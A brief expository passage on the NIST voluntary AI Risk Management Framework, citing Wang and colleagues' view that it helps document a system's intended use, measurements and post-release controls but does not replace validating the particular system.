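The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Wang and colleagues consider it useful for documenting a system's intended use, measurements and controls after release, but not a replacement for validating the particular system.
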